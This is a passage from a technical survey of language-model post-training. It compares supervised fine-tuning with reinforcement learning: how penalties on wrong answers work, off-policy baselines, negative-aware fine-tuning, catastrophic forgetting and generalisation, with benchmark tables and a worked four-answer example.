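| 3 (correct, common) | 0.15 | 0.186 | 0.380 |
| 4 (correct, rare) | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.051 |

Most of the probability taken from answer 1 goes to answer 2, which is also wrong. The policy will then sample answer 2 more often, and training will penalise that answer too. A penalty lowers the probability of one answer without identifying a better one, so how much each other answer gains depends on how probable the model already made it. The penalty also leaves the ratio between the two correct answers close to 3:1, whereas rewarding answer 3 raises it to 7.4:1.

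These are the effects of single samples. Averaged over fresh samples from the current policy, penalties and rewards have exactly the same effect. If p is the success rate, then

−Σ_wrong π(y) ∇log π(y) = −∇(1 − p) = ∇p = Σ_correct π(y) ∇log π(y)

Adding a constant to every weight doesn't change the expected gradient (the baseline result). Training on wrong answers alone can therefore differ from training on correct answers alone only because of sampling noise or because the samples came from an earlier version of the policy.

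#### Penalties on fresh samples

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling eight new answers from the model for each problem in a batch. One version learned only from the correct answers and another only from the wrong ones. A third learned from both but gave correct answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones.

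| Training signal | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training with penalties alone raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as GRPO, and kept pass@256 at the base model's level. Training with rewards alone lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are small in absolute terms, since AIME has 30 problems and each is worth 3.3 points.

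Sampling noise can explain why two signals with the same average gave such different results. On a problem that the model always solves, there are no wrong answers left to penalize, but rewards without a baseline continue to change the model. Each sampled solution becomes more likely to be sampled again, so chance alone can make one correct solution much more likely than the others. Penalties limit themselves, because an answer that becomes rarer is also penalized less often. Zhu and colleagues found that the model's answers stayed about as varied as the base model's when it was trained with penalties alone, and rapidly lost variety when it was trained with rewards alone. GRPO, whose baseline cancels the rewards when every answer in a group is correct, fell in between.

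Penalties depend on the model's other options, so they should work best on a model that already has good ones. A test on Qwen3-4B fits this. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested the model with its "thinking" mode, which lets it reason at length, switched off. Penalties alone raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with thinking on, while rewards alone did not improve its score. The researchers recommend their weighting for models with strong prior ability, such as Qwen, and don't show that it works on weaker ones.

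The choice of wrong answers may matter too. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model learned much more from near misses than from random errors, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning.

#### Penalties on old samples

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study what happens when an older policy μ supplied the samples. (REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient algorithm.) Their method maximises

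Σ μ(y) ( r(y) − V ) log π(y)

where V is an adjustable baseline. With 0/1 rewards, V = 0 is filtered SFT and V = 1 learns only from mistakes. On fresh samples V would make no difference on average, but on a fixed dataset it changes the policy at which training ends. The formula that Arnal and colleagues prove gives these results for samples from the base policy in the four-answer example:

| V | 1 (wrong) | 2 (wrong) | 3 (correct, common) | 4 (correct, rare) |
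|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.157 | 0.220 | 0.132 | 0.487 | 0.162 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is the exponential tilt at β = 0.5. A negative V gives every answer a positive weight. At V = −0.157, a correct answer gets exp(2) times the weight of a wrong one, as in weighted SFT. When V is positive, wrong answers get negative weights. Training continues to penalize these answers after the model has stopped giving them, because they are still in the dataset. This upsets the balance between the correct answers and eventually eliminates the rarer one.

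The theorem also gives a threshold for V, equal to the average reward of the sampling policy. As long as V stays below it, training to convergence never lowers the average reward. At the threshold, which is 0.2 in this example, the final policy generally gives only one answer. In a simulation with 100 options, repeated rounds couldn't reverse this collapse because the policy no longer sampled the better options.

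Llama-3.1-8B showed a similar threshold when Arnal and colleagues trained it on mathematics. They scored answers +1 or −1 and updated the sampling policy only every 250 steps. All seven runs that used the group's mean reward as the baseline collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1 kept training stable, but lowering it further tended to reduce accuracy.

Lowering the baseline by δ is the same as adding SFT. Where r̄ is the mean reward,

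( r − r̄ + δ ) log π = ( r − r̄ ) log π + δ log π

The last term trains the model to imitate every sampled answer, right or wrong, as *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) points out. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it as a regulariser that keeps the policy near the answers in the data. In the notation used here, it is a penalty of weight δ on KL(μ ‖ π).

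This stability limits how much the model can learn from old mistakes. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* argues that early stopping, a lower baseline and a KL penalty all work by partly or fully ignoring the negative examples. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently tested the lowered baseline with stale samples. The lowered baseline averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4 for GRPO, but GRPO scored higher on all three competition sets.

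Zhu and colleagues' best weighting corresponds to V = 0.91, far above the range that Arnal and colleagues found safe. The two results are compatible because Zhu and colleagues sampled new answers for every batch. Online RL adds these fresh samples, which one fixed batch can't supply, and they make strong penalties usable.

#### A supervised loss that uses mistakes

Negative weights aren't the only way to learn from wrong answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, short for Negative-aware Fine-Tuning, start from the fact that any policy is a mixture of its correct and wrong answers:

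π_old = p π₊ + (1 − p) π₋

Here p is the success rate, π₊ is the policy restricted to correct answers and π₋ is the policy restricted to wrong ones. In the four-answer example, π₊ is 0, 0, 0.75, 0.25 and π₋ is 0.625, 0.375, 0, 0. Filtered SFT trains the model π towards π₊. If π stands in for π₊, the equation implies a distribution for the wrong answers:

( π_old − p π ) / ( 1 − p )

NFT applies the ordinary SFT loss to the wrong samples under this implied distribution. Making them more likely there means making them less likely under π. Let u = π(y)/π_old(y). The loss on a wrong answer then pushes log π(y) down with strength

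p u / ( 1 − p u )

For a base success rate of 0.20, the push against each wrong answer starts at 0.25, compared with a push of 1 in favour of each correct answer. This matches the ratio between the sizes of the advantages, −0.2 and 0.8. The push shrinks as the wrong answer becomes less likely, and is only 0.02 when that answer's probability has fallen to a tenth of its original value. A fixed negative weight would keep pushing indefinitely.

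Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimizing the loss on wrong answers alone yields π₊. Within a round, NFT therefore has the same target as filtered SFT, and training on wrong answers helps only by making better use of a finite batch. With a suitable weight for each prompt, NFT's first update is identical to GRPO's. Unlike the derivation, the implementation applies the loss to each token separately and caps the penalty because very strong penalties lowered performance.

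In Chen and colleagues' mathematics tests, NFT averaged 51.7 on a 7-billion-parameter model, against 48.3 for repeated filtered SFT and 51.2 for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. On a 32-billion-parameter model, NFT scored 59.2, filtered SFT 52.8 and DAPO 59.9. Filtered SFT achieved 78% of NFT's improvement over the larger base model. Chen and colleagues suggest that negative examples become more important as models grow, but the smaller model had specialised mathematical training and the larger one hadn't, so size may not explain the wider gap between NFT and filtered SFT on the larger model.

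NFT shows that a model can learn from its mistakes about as well with a supervised loss as with RL. But NFT still samples new answers in every round, so it doesn't show that a single batch of mistakes would be enough.

### Staying close to the base model

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and RL cause. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each method, they tried dozens of settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities.

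GRPO improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty. SFT models that did equally well on the new tasks lost much more. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with a sharp decline on unrelated benchmarks.

The two methods had different targets, however. SFT trained the model to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, while GRPO reweighted the model's own answers.

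#### Forgetting follows the distribution

To separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data, Shenfeld and colleagues built a task small enough to train to convergence. A small network takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs a digit, which counts as correct if both are even or both are odd. Many different output distributions are therefore perfectly accurate. The network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, and they measured how much of this it forgot while training on digits.

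Divergence from the base model on the digits predicted forgetting almost regardless of the training method. KL(π₀ ‖ π) explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and KL(π ‖ π₀) explained 93%. Measures of how far the network's weights moved explained at most 58%. In the language models, where both accuracy and divergence are harder to estimate, KL(π₀ ‖ π) still explained 71%.

In this task one can also calculate which perfectly accurate distribution is closest to the base model. It is the base model's distribution restricted to correct digits, and it is also the target of filtered SFT. SFT on labels from this distribution caused less forgetting than RL. When the labels came from a network trained with RL, SFT caused about as much forgetting as RL.

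Supervised training on well-chosen labels therefore caused the least forgetting in this test. For a language model, nobody can calculate the closest correct distribution, but sampling from the base policy and discarding wrong answers approximates it. The results suggest that filtered SFT on one such batch would also cause little forgetting, though Shenfeld and colleagues didn't test that on a language model.

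They did run a related comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and SFT on correct answers freshly sampled from the model itself both learned the task with little divergence from the base. Ordinary SFT on another model's answers diverged more, and so did SimPO, a method that contrasts correct and incorrect answers from other models. Forgetting therefore depended much more on the source of the answers than on whether training used negative examples. The comparison covers only one task, but it contradicts Song Lai and colleagues, who reported in the same year that RL forgets less because it learns from negative examples.

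#### Does RL find the closest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient converges to the always-correct policy closest to the base policy. They treat each update as a complete round of filtered SFT, in which the model fits the current policy's correct answers exactly or almost exactly. An ordinary policy-gradient step moves the model only slightly in that direction before it samples again.

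In the four-answer example, a complete round of filtered SFT ends 1.61 nats from the base. RL with small plain-gradient steps puts almost all the probability on answer 3 and ends 1.90 nats from the base. This is farther than the nearest solution, but closer than SFT on the expert's answers in the earlier example, which ends 2.56 nats away.

It is still unclear why a shift on the new task should disrupt old abilities. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, so using a larger model did not prevent the disruption within this range.

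### Does RL generalise better?

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game and navigation, then tested them on altered versions of the tasks. According to *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026), SFT lowered performance on the altered versions by 8–80% across four task variants, while RL raised it by 3–61%. The latter paper attributes the drop to the SFT objective rather than data quality, because the same pattern appeared when the SFT examples contained errors and imperfect solutions.

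This doesn't rule out the data as a cause. Adding errors shows that flawless examples aren't the problem, but the remedy could be more varied examples or more explicit reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues trained without long written reasoning, and that a later study with similar findings trained only briefly. It also notes that many comparisons measure whether a model keeps its old abilities, not whether it can apply new ones to unfamiliar problems. The results of *RL's Razor* concern only whether old abilities are kept.

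#### A theory of which methods transfer

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) studies a simplified model in which the training data contain several problem-solving methods in different proportions, and test prompts require a different mixture. After a single large update, both SFT and RL solve problems like those in training. The paper proves that RL's error on the new mixtures is at most of order K⁻³, where K is the number of alternatives in the mixture. SFT has the same guarantee if the test mixture uses only methods whose probability in the training data is at least 1/log K.

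With K = 1,000, each method would need to make up about 14% of the examples. SFT might also succeed on rarer methods, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A dataset in which nearly every solution uses the same method therefore prepares a model poorly for problems that need another one, and collecting more solutions that use the dominant method wouldn't change that.

The theory covers a shallow network and an RL objective without a KL penalty, and its RL update uses the exact expected reward. A language model that never samples a rare method can't learn from that method's reward, so the guarantee probably overstates how well RL works in practice.

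#### Changing the loss instead of the data

Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the same examples as SFT but multiplies the loss by the model's probability of the example answer. This cancels the 1/π factor that appears when SFT is written as RL. The table shows how strongly each method raises the logit of an example token that the model assigns probability p.

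| p | SFT: 1 − p | DFT: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

SFT changes the model most on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. DFT almost ignores these tokens and concentrates on those that already have a reasonable probability. This should reduce damage when the low-probability tokens reflect only a difference in style, but it also makes it hard to teach the model a step that it would almost never take by itself.

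*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* reports that ordinary SFT lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 6.68% to 2.48%, while DFT raised it to 8.56%. The choice of loss clearly matters in that set-up, but the absolute scores are low. Chen and colleagues measured 13.3% for the same model on the same competition before any training, so differences in prompts and test settings may change accuracy by more than DFT did.

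DFT shows that SFT on a fixed dataset can harm a model less than it does with the ordinary loss. But SFT still has a different target from RL, because the example answers still come from a source other than the model and the loss still doesn't use a reward.

### Mistakes that appear during training

Better data can prevent much of the forgetting and some of the failure to generalise. Developers can favour correct answers to which the base policy assigns high probability, include several methods for each type of problem, and write out the reasoning. These aims can conflict, because solving unfamiliar problems may require a method that the base policy rarely uses.

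Data collected in advance can't reveal mistakes that the model has yet to make. When the penalty on answer 1 made answer 2 more common, the original samples could still have corrected the problem because they contained answer 2 many times. With long answers, the mistake that becomes common may be one that the base policy made once in a million attempts. A batch from the base policy will probably not contain it, but online sampling will find it once it becomes common. Weighted SFT with only positive weights is less prone to this problem because it raises the probability of answers in the dataset instead of lowering it.

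A related argument for online training is that a model has to learn to recover from its own errors, which expert examples rarely contain. Swamy and colleagues doubt that this applies to ordinary text generation, because a model can't delete a token it has written. The argument is more plausible for models that write long reasoning, which can correct an error in the next line, and for agents that can undo an action.

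For learned preferences, enough data should in theory remove the advantage of fitting a reward model first, since the comparisons would eventually determine the best policy everywhere. Swamy and colleagues tested this by training on fractions of their summarisation data. In the original version of the paper, the gap between online and offline training stayed at 10 to 12 points as the dataset grew to its full size.
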